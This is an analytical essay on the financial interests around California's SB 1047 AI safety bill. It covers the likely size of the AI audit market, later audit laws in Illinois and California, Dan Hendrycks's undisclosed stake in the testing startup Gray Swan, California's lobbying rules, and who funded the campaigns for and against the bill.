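The size of the market depends on the number of covered developers, the hours an audit takes, and the hourly price. No audit under SB 1047 took place, so the table uses a guess of 4,000 hours, or ten people working full time for ten weeks. The lower price, $148 an hour, is what Rinehart found cybersecurity consultants charging. The higher price, $500, is an assumption about what a large accounting firm might charge.

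| Covered developers | At $148 an hour ($592,000 per audit) | At $500 an hour ($2 million per audit) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (OpenAI and xAI) | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| 5 (adding Google, Anthropic and Meta) | $3 million | $10 million |
| 15 (the most that federal officials expected their reporting rule to cover) | $8.9 million | $30 million |

If an audit took three times as long, the largest estimate would be $90 million. For the market to reach $100 million a year, each of 15 developers would have to pay nearly $7 million. If five developers each paid $2 million per audit, starting audits in 2026 instead of 2028 would have earned auditors an extra $20 million in total.

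The market for testing is harder to estimate because it could have been zero. If five developers each released two covered models a year and paid outsiders $1 million to test each one, testing firms would have earned $10 million a year, but they would have earned some of that without the bill.

These sums would hardly have interested a big accounting firm, but they could have mattered a lot to a startup, since a third of a $10 million market is $3.3 million a year. A state mandate might also have persuaded banks, hospitals and other governments to want audits too, so an AI auditing company could have gained more indirectly than it earned in fees from covered developers. By October 2026, California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026).

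Mandatory audits can enlarge the auditing industry. The committee's 2025 analysis attributed the existence of many AI auditing firms largely to a 2021 New York City law that required audits of automated hiring tools. That law covered hiring for any job in the city, so it gave auditors many more potential customers than SB 1047 would have.

Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, did the same on a much larger scale. Section 404 requires managers of public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting and an outside auditor to give an opinion on those controls. Audit fees rose sharply in 2004, when large companies first had to comply. Small companies paid more relative to their revenue, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest from the requirement for an auditor's opinion on their controls.

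SB 1047's requirement that auditors assess internal controls resembles Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but Section 404 applied to thousands of companies, far more than SB 1047 would have covered. Accounting firms earned higher fees under Sarbanes-Oxley even though their main professional body had lobbied against it in the Senate. Higher fees after a mandate are therefore weak evidence that auditors were behind it.

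### Illinois's compulsory audits

After the veto, California legislators repeatedly added audit requirements to AI bills and then removed them, including from SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier models, and from bills on companion chatbots and AI in health care. As of July 2026, the committee counted no enacted California law that required an independent audit of an AI system. This suggests that auditors had little power to create a market for themselves through legislation.

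Illinois went further. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The law requires developers of large models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have a yearly outside audit, starting in 2028. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any material departures from it, and assess the developer's internal controls. Much of this closely follows the audit clause in SB 1047. For a company at the revenue threshold, a $2 million audit would cost 0.4 percent of annual revenue.

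Illinois deals with auditors' conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure. The audit report must list the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts they had, and the auditor's procedures for managing them. That is more than SB 1047 would have required before California wrote its rules, but disclosure does not stop an auditor with a conflict from continuing the work. State officials can read the reports, but the public gets only a high-level summary.

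OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill. Because both would be customers of the compliance industry, their support makes it hard to sustain the charge that the industry is enriching itself through the law. The bill exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, so it would do little to burden startups, though a critic could still suspect the labs of wanting to burden their rivals.

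### SB 813 and AB 1405

Two California laws that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire them. Under AB 1405, from January 2029 only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-designated "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that companies still have one incentive to buy an audit, because having had one is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues them over harm from their AI.

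AB 1405 has much stricter rules on independence than Illinois or SB 1047. Auditors may not take on a client if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not evaluate their own earlier work, so a startup that tested a lab's model in March could not audit that test in October. They also may not assign anyone to an audit who was materially responsible for the audit's subject at the client within the past 12 months. Verification organizations must also report funding sources that bear on their independence.

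Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored SB 813. The supporters registered in July included the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, and Eticas, which audits algorithms and so had an obvious commercial interest. Of SB 1047's three sponsors, only Encode, formerly Encode Justice, registered a position, and it asked for changes first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was not on the list, so if it was trying to build a market for AI auditors in 2024, it passed up a good opportunity to help one two years later.

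OpenAI supported both auditing bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that they would add to regulatory fragmentation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). TechNet also feared a patchwork of state rules, and the Chamber of Commerce doubted that a seven-member commission could set standards for every industry. None of these objections concerned whether the bills' backers wanted to sell audits.

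The objection would have had some basis. The committee wrote in its 2025 analysis that AB 1405 would "help promote this burgeoning industry". As evidence of demand, it cited a survey by KPMG, one of the world's largest audit firms, in which 91 percent of business leaders called regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI use.

AB 1405 also restricts who may sell audits, which the enrolled SB 1047 mostly left for later. It favours accountants, since those in good standing with the state's accountancy board automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting rules. In July the committee proposed reserving a seat on the new standards commission for an accountant with experience in AI assurance. That would have let someone from a profession that sells audits help decide what an audit should involve.

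Newsom has since proposed a much larger role for outside evaluators. On November 18, 2026, he released recommendations that would require independent testing and verification throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They also include licensing auditors and considering whether state officials should assign them to companies, CalMatters reported. Assignment would reduce the pressure that Saurous described, because an auditor would no longer need to please a lab to get more work. In June, Anthropic had proposed government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that none would depend on a single developer.

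The recommendations also include a surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for the CalCompute cluster first proposed in SB 1047. This would give the state its own financial interest in expensive audits. None of the recommendations was law when Wiblin urged people to support them in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, and the legislature was not due back until December 7.

If legislators adopt the plan, the charge will fit it much better than it fit SB 1047, because developers will have to pay outsiders for testing as well as audits, and only state-licensed firms will be able to do the work. Critics will still need to find someone who promoted the plan and stood to profit from it.

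## Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks had a conflict of interest over SB 1047. In the summer of 2024 he ran the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored the bill, and he owned part of Gray Swan, a startup that sold tools for testing AI models. The bill would have given large developers another reason to buy such tools. Nine days after Gray Swan's public launch, following criticism on X and in the press, the company announced that he would give up his shares. There is no good evidence that the shares influenced the bill, but he should have told legislators about them before he testified.

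### Hendrycks and the origins of the bill

Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, after finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley. In May 2023 it published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which more than 500 academics and industry leaders signed. Later that year Hendrycks told TIME that he feared an international AI arms race, which he thought would have an 80 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that could kill all or most of humanity.

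Hendrycks gave these warnings well before Gray Swan launched a product, so money probably doesn't explain his support for the bill as a whole. It could still have influenced smaller choices, such as how much outside testing he thought the bill should require.

Wiener approached the sponsors first. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund said on a podcast in May 2024 that Wiener had published an outline of a bill and asked the sponsors to help him flesh it out. Wiener dated the outline to September 2023 in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), a transcript of the July 2 hearing. Calvin also said that the Center set up the Action Fund partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept asking for help, and charities can do only limited lobbying.

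The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the staff analysis for the April hearing, named the Action Fund as a co-sponsor. Anyone following the bill could have known that Hendrycks's organisation co-sponsored it, but not that he part-owned a company that might benefit.

### The July 2 hearing

Hendrycks was one of two main witnesses for SB 1047 at the Assembly Judiciary Committee's July 2 hearing, where each had about two minutes to speak. He introduced himself as an AI researcher and director of the Center and said that its sister organisation was co-sponsoring the bill, but he did not mention Gray Swan at any point. To show his expertise, he cited a mathematical function he had contributed to, which ChatGPT uses, and a test related to weapons of mass destruction that he had created with Scale AI, a company that labels training data.

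Hendrycks told the committee that SB 1047 would set "clear requirements around safety testing" and so give companies strong incentives to prioritise safety. Two weeks later, Gray Swan launched a product for testing AI models. A legislator who learned of the company afterwards would have had good reason to feel misled, even if the testimony was true and sincere.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who testified against the bill, was more open about his interests than Hendrycks. Stoica named four companies he had co-founded and said three of them were commercialising AI. He probably meant this as a credential, but it also showed the committee how he might gain or lose from the bill.

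Nobody at the committee hearing asked Hendrycks to disclose his stake in Gray Swan. The chair, Ash Kalra, told members of the public to give their name, organisation and position on the bill, and no legislator asked either side's witnesses about their investments. According to Pirate Wires, Gray Swan had been working in stealth mode, meaning it had not yet publicised its business, so legislators would have had trouble finding out about his stake on their own. Hendrycks may have told Wiener about it privately, though neither the replies that Pirate Wires quoted nor Gray Swan's later statement mentions this.

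### The launch and the Pirate Wires article

Gray Swan launched publicly on July 16 with two products. Shade automatically attacked a customer's AI model to find weaknesses in its safeguards. Cygnet was a language model built to refuse harmful requests even when a user tried to trick it.

By Wednesday people on X were accusing Hendrycks of a conflict of interest, and he was replying to them. Pirate Wires (2024) published its article on July 19. A newsletter copy, *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024), is dated June 19, which must be a mistake because the article describes the July 2 hearing and the launch. The June date would imply that Hendrycks testified without mentioning Gray Swan after a journalist had already exposed his stake.

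Gorrell's argument had six steps. Some rested on facts he had documented, and others on inference.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The Center created the Action Fund after Wiener contacted it | Calvin's podcast interview | Yes |
| The Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name" | Wiener asked the sponsors to help flesh out his outline | Inferred. Calvin said that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions |
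| Hendrycks was deeply involved | His long thread defending the bill on X, and his testimony | Yes for the advocacy. His part in the drafting was an inference |
| Developers would want Gray Swan's tools because of the bill | The tools and the bill's testing duties | Inferred, but plausible |
| Hendrycks would profit | He was a co-founder | Likely if the previous step holds, though the amount is unknown |
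| He would gain great power over safety standards and their enforcement | Gray Swan's tools might set best practices | Mostly wrong |

The third step gained some support in November, when Goldman (2024) wrote in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks had played "a big role in drafting" SB 1047. That does not mean he chose particular clauses, and Wiener could reject anything he suggested.

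The last step of the argument is the weakest. A company that makes a popular testing tool can influence what others regard as good testing, and Hendrycks already had some of this influence through his published research. But the Attorney General, not Gray Swan, would have enforced the bill, and developers could have used a competitor's tools or their own.

Gorrell also reported that Gray Swan had won a British government contract worth about £129,000 to provide safeguards and measure what AI models could do in cyberattacks. He suggested this put the company in a good position to sponsor similar legislation in Britain. A contract of that size is weak evidence of political influence, but it does show that the company had a government customer before any law required AI developers to buy tests.

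Pirate Wires later added two editor's notes. The first corrected a statement that the bill would let the Frontier Model Division designate outside auditors. That statement may have been close to correct, because the Assembly privacy committee's June amendments had limited the work to state-accredited auditors.

The second note concerned who had approached whom. Calvin told Pirate Wires that the Action Fund was created after Wiener asked about co-sponsorship, so the editors revised their account to say that Wiener contacted the Center, the Center created the fund, and Wiener then asked the fund to co-sponsor the bill. Neither note changed the claims about Gray Swan. But because Wiener made the first approach, it is a little harder to argue that Hendrycks thought up the bill to find customers for his company.

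### Testing without auditing

Hendrycks's main defence was that SB 1047 required a different kind of audit from anything Gray Swan might do. He compared the bill's audits to the work of the accounting firm PwC. He wrote that an auditor would check whether a developer had done what it said it had done, not whether its testing was good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not intend to offer the audits the bill required, and that he was not involved in any such efforts.

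The comparison was mostly accurate, although auditors would sometimes have had to judge the quality of the tests too.

Gorrell's best point was that Gray Swan could have profited without auditing anyone. He argued that an auditor like PwC would need test results to review, and that a tool like Shade could produce them. The developer would buy the tool to meet its testing duties, and the auditor would then check the developer's records. Hendrycks did not address this in his answer about audits.

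In a statement published on July 25, Gray Swan (2024) wrote that it held no position on SB 1047, that it was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and that it did not design its products to satisfy the bill's auditing requirements. It also said that its business model was "independent from the provisions of the bill". The company did not address whether customers might still buy its products to comply with the bill. A developer that had to show that its safeguards worked could have used Shade for this, along with tests for biological and other dangers that Shade did not cover.

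Gorrell overstated the point when he wrote that an audit would depend on data from a tool like Shade, since developers could have collected the data with their own software and staff. By then, the Assembly privacy committee had also made the bill less favourable to testing firms by removing its reference to outside experts. The argument applied even less to Cygnet, because a company that has spent over $100 million on its own model has little use for another company's, though it might have paid for the technique behind Cygnet.

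A rough calculation gives some idea of how much money was involved. The figures are invented, apart from the first, which is the earlier guess that five developers might spend $10 million a year on outside testing:

- Half of the $10 million would not have been spent without the bill, which leaves $5 million.
- Gray Swan wins a quarter of that, or $1.25 million a year.
- Investors value the company at ten times its annual revenue, so the bill adds $12.5 million to its value.
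- A founder who owns 10 percent gains $1.25 million on paper.

With a smaller stake or a lower valuation, the gain could easily be a tenth of that. But even $125,000 is enough to require disclosure from someone advising on the bill.

Hendrycks's conduct is better evidence of his motives than the size of his possible gain. The sponsors backed the bill before it contained compulsory audits, and Hendrycks testified for it two weeks after the committee deleted the phrase most useful to testing firms. His organisation kept supporting the bill after he agreed to give up his shares and no longer stood to gain from Gray Swan's sales. Someone who wanted the law mainly for the money would probably have lost interest.

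### What the law required him to disclose

California law probably did not require Hendrycks to disclose his stake in Gray Swan. The Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019) explains who counts as a lobbyist and must therefore file reports with the state. It has separate tests for people who speak for their employer and people who speak for someone else.

Someone who speaks only for their employer becomes a lobbyist by spending at least a third of their paid time in a calendar month communicating directly with officials, which is about 53 hours for a person who works 160 paid hours a month. Testifying to a legislative committee counts, but two minutes of testimony and some questions would have added little to the total. Preparation time does not count.

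Someone who speaks for another organisation becomes a lobbyist by earning $2,000 or more in a month for communicating with officials. This test could have applied to Hendrycks because he ran the Center, while the Action Fund sponsored the bill. If the fund had paid him $2,000 in a month for work that included talking to legislators, the state could have presumed that the payment was for lobbying, and he would have had to produce evidence that it was for something else. If the fund paid him nothing, he was not legally lobbying for it, since the rules exempt volunteers.

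The manual also exempts an employee who meets officials as a subject expert alongside the employer's registered lobbyist. These exemptions are sensible, because legislators need to hear from scientists, who would be less willing to come if they had to register first. But under these exemptions, the people with the most technical influence over a bill often don't have to report anything.

Registration would not have revealed the stake in any case. Lobbying reports cover payments for lobbying and spending that benefits officials, not the companies a lobbyist owns.

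A rule closer to Hendrycks's situation bars lobbyists from accepting payments that depend on whether a bill passes, according to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). Shares in a company that would benefit from a bill can give their owner a similar incentive. But a co-founder's shares are not a payment for lobbying, so the rule doesn't cover them. If it did, it would also affect many executives and investors who lobby for their own companies.

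The state's main conflict-of-interest rules apply to public officials. Legislators, for example, must report their financial interests every year. Hendrycks held no public office, so these rules did not apply to him. SB 1047's own ban on financial interests would have covered only members of the Board of Frontier Models, who would have taken office after the bill passed.

Federal tax law also bars a charity like the Center from serving the private interests of its insiders. Supporting a law that fits the charity's stated purpose would probably not break that rule just because the director owned shares in a company that might gain. The Center's board should still have known about Gray Swan, so that it could decide whether someone else should speak for the bill.

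A committee could fix much of this without a new law by asking the main witnesses on both sides whether they have a financial interest in the bill. Astral Codex Ten quoted a complaint that Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's op-ed against SB 1047 did not mention that she had founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

### The divestment and the $20 million claim

Gray Swan said in its July 25 statement that Hendrycks would divest his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and continue as an adviser without pay or equity. Hendrycks announced the same on X.

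The statement did not include the stake's value, the date of the transfer or the recipient. Divesting can mean selling shares, returning them to the company or giving them away. If Hendrycks had sold them to a friend who promised to sell them back, he would still have had an interest in the bill. If he had given them to the Center, his charity would have stood to profit from a law that its lobbying arm was sponsoring. Nothing suggests that he did either, but disclosing where the shares went would have settled the matter.

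The best-known figure for what Hendrycks gave up, $20 million, refers to equity in xAI that he says he turned down, not to his Gray Swan stake. Astral Codex Ten wrote after the veto that he "gave away ~$20 million in AI company equity" because trolls had used it to discredit his lobbying. After some readers objected, the blog added a footnote explaining that the Gray Swan stake was worth far less.

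Hendrycks gave up shares in Gray Swan that he already owned, after critics had complained about them. He says he also refused shares in xAI, but that was probably not a response to the dispute over SB 1047, because he had already told TIME in 2023 that he had no equity in the company. The only evidence for the refusal seems to be his own word.

The $20 million figure for Hendrycks's stake should have made people suspicious. If he had owned a fifth of Gray Swan, the company would have had to be worth $100 million, a very high valuation for a startup that had only just announced its first products.

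Some readers also disliked the word "trolls". One commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that the critics might have been pointing out a real conflict of interest. Another wrote that Hendrycks had divested only after people caught him. There was a conflict, and he did divest after critics raised it, but the timing can be read more kindly. Gray Swan had been public for only nine days, and many founders would have kept their shares and waited for the story to pass.

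Giving up the shares removed Hendrycks's financial interest in the bill's outcome, assuming he did so promptly and without any arrangement to get them back. The announcement came three weeks before the August amendments, so he no longer stood to profit while the text was being finalized.

Giving up his stake did not change what had happened earlier. Hendrycks had a stake that the public did not know about for at least part of the time his organisation was advising Wiener, and he had one when he testified. He also remained an adviser to Gray Swan. An unpaid adviser may still want a company to succeed, out of loyalty to the other founders or pride in the work, but this is a much weaker incentive than owning part of it.

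### His advisory roles at xAI and Scale AI

Hendrycks was also the safety adviser to xAI, which SB 1047 would have regulated. In 2023 the Center's newsletter warned that a new AI company from Musk would probably increase competition among developers and leave less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior xAI employee, to ask how the company planned to approach safety, and this led to the job. He told TIME that he accepted a salary of $1 a year and no equity to avoid conflicts of interest.

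Hendrycks's role as an adviser to xAI was public from the start. Peters and Roth (2023) reported it for The Verge in July 2023, in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*, and the Center linked to the article on its website. VentureBeat also covered the appointment and the Center's sources of funding. He was still advising xAI on the same terms in April 2025, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI.

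A $1 salary removes nearly all of an adviser's financial interest in a company, but the adviser can still favour it over its competitors. At the July 2 hearing, an Assembly member asked whether it was wise to rely on voluntary commitments. Hendrycks answered by criticising Meta and Microsoft for disbanding their responsible AI teams, and OpenAI for losing its safety staff. Meta and OpenAI competed with xAI, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. The criticism was relevant, and anyone worried about AI safety might have made it, but the committee could have weighed it better if he had mentioned that he advised xAI.

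Critics of the bill rarely raised Hendrycks's advisory role at xAI, probably because the bill would have added to the company's costs, which made it hard to accuse him of using the bill to enrich it. The Pirate Wires article did not mention xAI, although his link to a company the bill would have covered was easier to establish than the link between Shade and the bill's testing duties.

Several commenters on Astral Codex Ten suspected that the bill would help xAI, but they were talking about Musk, who endorsed it in August. They thought he operated in Texas and wanted to hurt competitors in California. They were mistaken, because a company could not escape the bill by moving to Texas. Wiener had made the same point about Miami at the hearing.

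In November 2024, six weeks after the veto, Hendrycks also became an adviser to Scale AI. He told Goldman that the job paid $12 a year, compared with $1 at xAI, and that he had been working with Scale on evaluating AI models for the previous year. Part of that work therefore took place while the bill was before the legislature, and Scale might have sold more evaluations if the bill had passed. But Hendrycks said he had no equity in Scale, and he had named it as his research partner in his testimony.

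### Gray Swan since 2024

Gray Swan has done well without SB 1047. On May 28, 2026, it announced a $40 million funding round led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona. Other investors included Samsung Next, Snowflake Ventures and Hudson River Trading. The announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform.

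RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* reported that 11 recent system cards, in which labs describe how they tested a new model, listed Gray Swan as a security evaluator. SB 1047 would also have required labs to name the outside testers they relied on.

Gorrell was right about who might become Gray Swan's customers. SB 1047 would have covered, or very likely covered, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and all three buy the kind of service he expected them to need. But he thought the bill would create this market, which grew without it. California has not required developers to buy outside tests or audits, and OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047 before becoming Gray Swan customers.

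This is evidence that Gray Swan did not need the law, though the law might still have helped it by leading some developers to buy tests earlier or buy more of them. But if labs were going to pay for much of this testing anyway, probably only a small share of Gray Swan's value depended on SB 1047.

The $40 million round also gives a better idea of what Hendrycks may have given up. Suppose the investors received a fifth of the company, which would value it at $200 million. A founder who had kept 10 percent until then would own 8 percent afterwards, worth $16 million. The real figure could be much higher or lower, since he may have owned a different share and there may have been other funding rounds. On these assumptions, his stake would have been worth close to the $20 million that Astral Codex Ten mistakenly gave as its value in 2024, and he would have lost far more by divesting than the bill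 was likely to bring him.

As far as is publicly known, Gray Swan has also kept its promise not to become a compliance auditor. It has given up little business by doing so, since compulsory audits in Illinois do not begin until 2028. If it did become an auditor, California's new independence rules would bar it from some of the most valuable work, auditing the labs that already use its tests.

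## Who paid for the campaigns for and against the bill

Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan were a small part of the money connected to SB 1047. His charity had received about $10 million from a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. A venture capital firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies ran the loudest campaign against the bill. The opponents had far more money at stake than the supporters, who had more influence over the bill's text. State records do not show how much either side spent on the bill.

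### The network behind the bill

In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, an August 2024 essay for Pirate Wires, Ball argued that Wiener had taken his views on AI from effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them think that advanced AI could kill a large part of humanity. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, makes grants on similar principles. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

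Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety had already received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy when Wiener turned to the center for help. He also described an older connection between Wiener and Open Philanthropy, which was an early funder of the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement. The movement campaigns for cities to allow more housing, and Wiener had championed it since at least 2018. By Ball's account, the foundation had given the movement about $5 million by late 2023. That included $500,000 to the nonprofit California YIMBY by the time it sponsored SB 10, a housing bill by Wiener that Newsom signed in 2021.

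The housing connection may have made Wiener more willing to listen to people from effective altruism, but it is weak evidence that they controlled him. The money went to groups that already agreed with him about housing, and none of Ball's figures is a payment to Wiener.

The $10 million is also a poor guide to what the Center spent on SB 1047. Federal tax law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying. Under an optional formula, a charity that spends $5 million a year may use at most $400,000 of it to lobby, and no charity may use more than $1 million. The Center also ran a research programme, so most of the grant money probably had nothing to do with the bill.

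The Center legally avoided that limit by setting up the Action Fund to lobby on its behalf. Ball's figure is for grants to the Center, and he does not say who paid for the Action Fund's lobbying. Federal law generally lets advocacy groups of this kind keep their donors' names private, so the public could not necessarily see who was funding the bill's sponsor.

### Who wrote the text

Ball and Pirate Wires both said that the Center or its fund had written the bill "in all but name". Calvin had said on a podcast in May that the fund gave technical advice and that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. This was two months before anyone brought up Gray Swan, so he had little reason to play down the Center's role, although most lobbyists would give a senator the credit.

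The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, written from the supporters' side, says the bill's three sponsors supplied much of its detail. Outside groups often draft bills in California, and a senator can reject a clause even if an adviser wrote most of it. The Center and its fund probably wrote or heavily shaped much of the early text on dangerous capabilities.

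They did not write all of the bill, however. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis attributes the argument for a section on prices to Economic Security California Action, another sponsor. The group wanted uniform prices because it thought that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could favour some customers over others, a concern more about monopoly than catastrophe. An Assembly committee added the compulsory audit, and several of the August changes followed Anthropic's requests.

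The same analysis shows that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, supported the bill but worried about capture too. The bill let the state take private donations to build the CalCompute cluster, and the institute warned that the money would probably come from companies the bill regulated, which could "implicitly facilitate regulatory capture".

### Ideology and money

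A conflict of interest involves a private stake, which was missing from most of what Ball described. Open Philanthropy gives its money away and would have earned nothing from the bill. The Center's staff depended on donors who feared AI, but those donors might have given just as much after a veto. Hendrycks, however, owned shares in Gray Swan that could have gained value if the bill had passed.

Moskovitz did have a private stake in the industry, as an early investor in Anthropic. SB 1047 would have regulated Anthropic, which refused to support the bill until legislators had weakened it. Funding a campaign for the original bill would therefore have been an unlikely way to protect his investment.

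Ball also thought that people who help draft a law are well placed to get jobs enforcing it. This was a reasonable worry while the bill included the Frontier Model Division, which would have needed staff who understood AI safety. But the enrolled bill reserved only one seat for an AI safety expert, on a nine-member board that appeared to be part-time, so the prospect of a job was a much weaker motive by then.

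Ideological influence can still produce bad laws. A foundation that pays for policy staff helps determine who is available to advise legislators, and Ball thought that effective altruists were "the only ones who showed up" in the early days. He contrasted Sacramento, which he called a monoculture, with the US Senate, whose AI forums in 2023 heard from more than 150 people. But by April 2024 nine trade associations had registered opposition to SB 1047 with the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Over the summer, legislators rewrote the bill, largely in response to objections like theirs.

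The committee listed 38 supporters besides the three sponsors. Many were small AI safety groups, but the list also included startups, two venture funds and a district council of ironworkers. One supporter, ForHumanity, writes criteria for auditing AI systems and so had a possible interest in audits, but it signed up before the bill required outside audits.

### The investors' holdings

Andreessen Horowitz was open about its general interest, telling Wiener in the second paragraph of its August letter that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and managed funds with investments in "nearly 100 AI development firms". In the firm's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha*, Midha said founders and "the investor community" felt blindsided.

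The firm was less open about how large some of those companies were. Transformer reported that both Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator owned stakes in OpenAI. Lovely added that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Facebook and that Andreessen sat on the board of its parent company. He complained that the firm, which described itself as a champion of "little tech", had not mentioned any of this.

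The investors' stakes in OpenAI make "Little Tech" a misleading label. On this bill they wanted the same thing as OpenAI and Meta, two of the largest developers it would have covered. But the stakes do not show that the investors were secretly protecting a market leader. If SB 1047 had shielded OpenAI from competition, as they claimed it would, they would have gained on that holding and lost on their startups.

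A rough calculation suggests that the investors had much more at stake than Hendrycks. If $5 billion of Andreessen Horowitz's money was in AI developers and the firm expected the bill to reduce their value by 1 percent, the expected loss to its funds was $50 million. Venture capital partners usually keep about a fifth of a fund's profits, so their share of the loss would be $10 million. Similar guesswork put Hendrycks's possible gain at $1.25 million. Both figures are invented, and the investors' real loss would probably have been smaller, since the bill would have covered very few of their companies. But the firm's motive depended on the loss it expected, and it told Wiener that it expected serious damage.

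The firm set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for Californians to send to their legislators. According to *Lies and deception* (2024), a hostile article that Lovely co-wrote, the firm also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and encouraged senior politicians to criticise the bill. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute told Pluribus News that investors had mobilised a network of AI companies, which made the opposition look larger than polls suggested it was. He said a big part of their motive was "dollar sign related".

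### Fei-Fei Li and World Labs

Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was one of the most influential critics of SB 1047. In an August 2024 Fortune op-ed, she wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. Lovely reported that the op-ed did not mention Andreessen Horowitz's recent investment in her startup, World Labs.

The omission mattered because other people relied on the op-ed. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, cited Li approvingly when she came out against the bill. OpenAI then cited the opposition of Pelosi and other members of Congress in its letter. To readers, a respected scientist, a senior Democrat and an AI company would have appeared to reach the same conclusion independently. Few would have known that Li shared an investor with OpenAI, or that this investor was running the main campaign against the bill.

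Li's financial interest was probably weaker than Hendrycks's. The bill would have covered World Labs only if the company had trained or heavily fine-tuned a very expensive model. Many academics also shared her opinion about open-source AI, and she may well have held it before she had any investors. But Hendrycks could give up his shares and go on running his charity, while Li could hardly give up a company she had founded and led.

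On September 29, the day he vetoed the bill, Newsom named Li as one of the experts who would help California design rules for AI. Critics could reasonably ask whether someone with an AI company should advise the state on regulating the industry, especially when her investor had just fought SB 1047. However, a California Senate press release later drew on the working group's report to argue for Wiener's next AI bill, SB 53, which, according to the release, would write the labs' voluntary safety commitments into law.

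### Who funds the trade groups

Large technology companies pay for several of the groups that opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that it would harm competition. The Chamber of Progress told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the bill would entrench "the largest incumbent players". In 2025 Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* listed Google, Apple and Amazon among the group's funders.

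The investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator later led the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that describes itself as a coalition of startups and entrepreneurs. In 2025 it spent over $50,000 on advertising in about three months, some of it against a bill on AI companions for children. The network played no part in the fight over SB 1047, but it shows that investors may direct a group with "innovators" in its name.

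Lovely reported that Zoe Lofgren, the congresswoman who wrote to Wiener and Newsom against the bill, had taken hundreds of thousands of dollars from big technology companies and venture capital, and that her daughter worked on Google's legal team. Federal law makes campaign donations public, and any member whose district covers much of Silicon Valley would receive some from the industry. Lofgren also had no vote on a state bill, and her letters can be judged on their arguments.

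### What the lobbying reports show

Organisations that hire lobbyists in California must report their spending to the secretary of state every quarter (CalMatters, 2025). They reported spending a record $545 million in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Energy, Tech Led Lobbying Spending of $545 Million in California* (2025). But they do not have to report how much they spent on each bill. The table gives the totals for July to September, when the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it.

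| Group | Position on SB 1047 | Spending on all California lobbying, July to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Opposed unless amended | More than $10.7 million, of which about $9.7 million paid for a campaign about journalism bills |
| Amazon | None of its own; belonged to TechNet, which opposed the bill | More than $918,000 |
| Meta | Opposed | Nearly $366,000 |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No figure in the main news reports |
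| Anthropic | Qualified approval after the August amendments | No figure in the main news reports |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association | Opposed | At least $7 million, counting only what Google paid it |
| TechNet, Chamber of Progress, California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | No figures in the main news reports |
| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Opposed | No figures in the main news reports |
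| The three sponsors | Supported | No figures in the main news reports |

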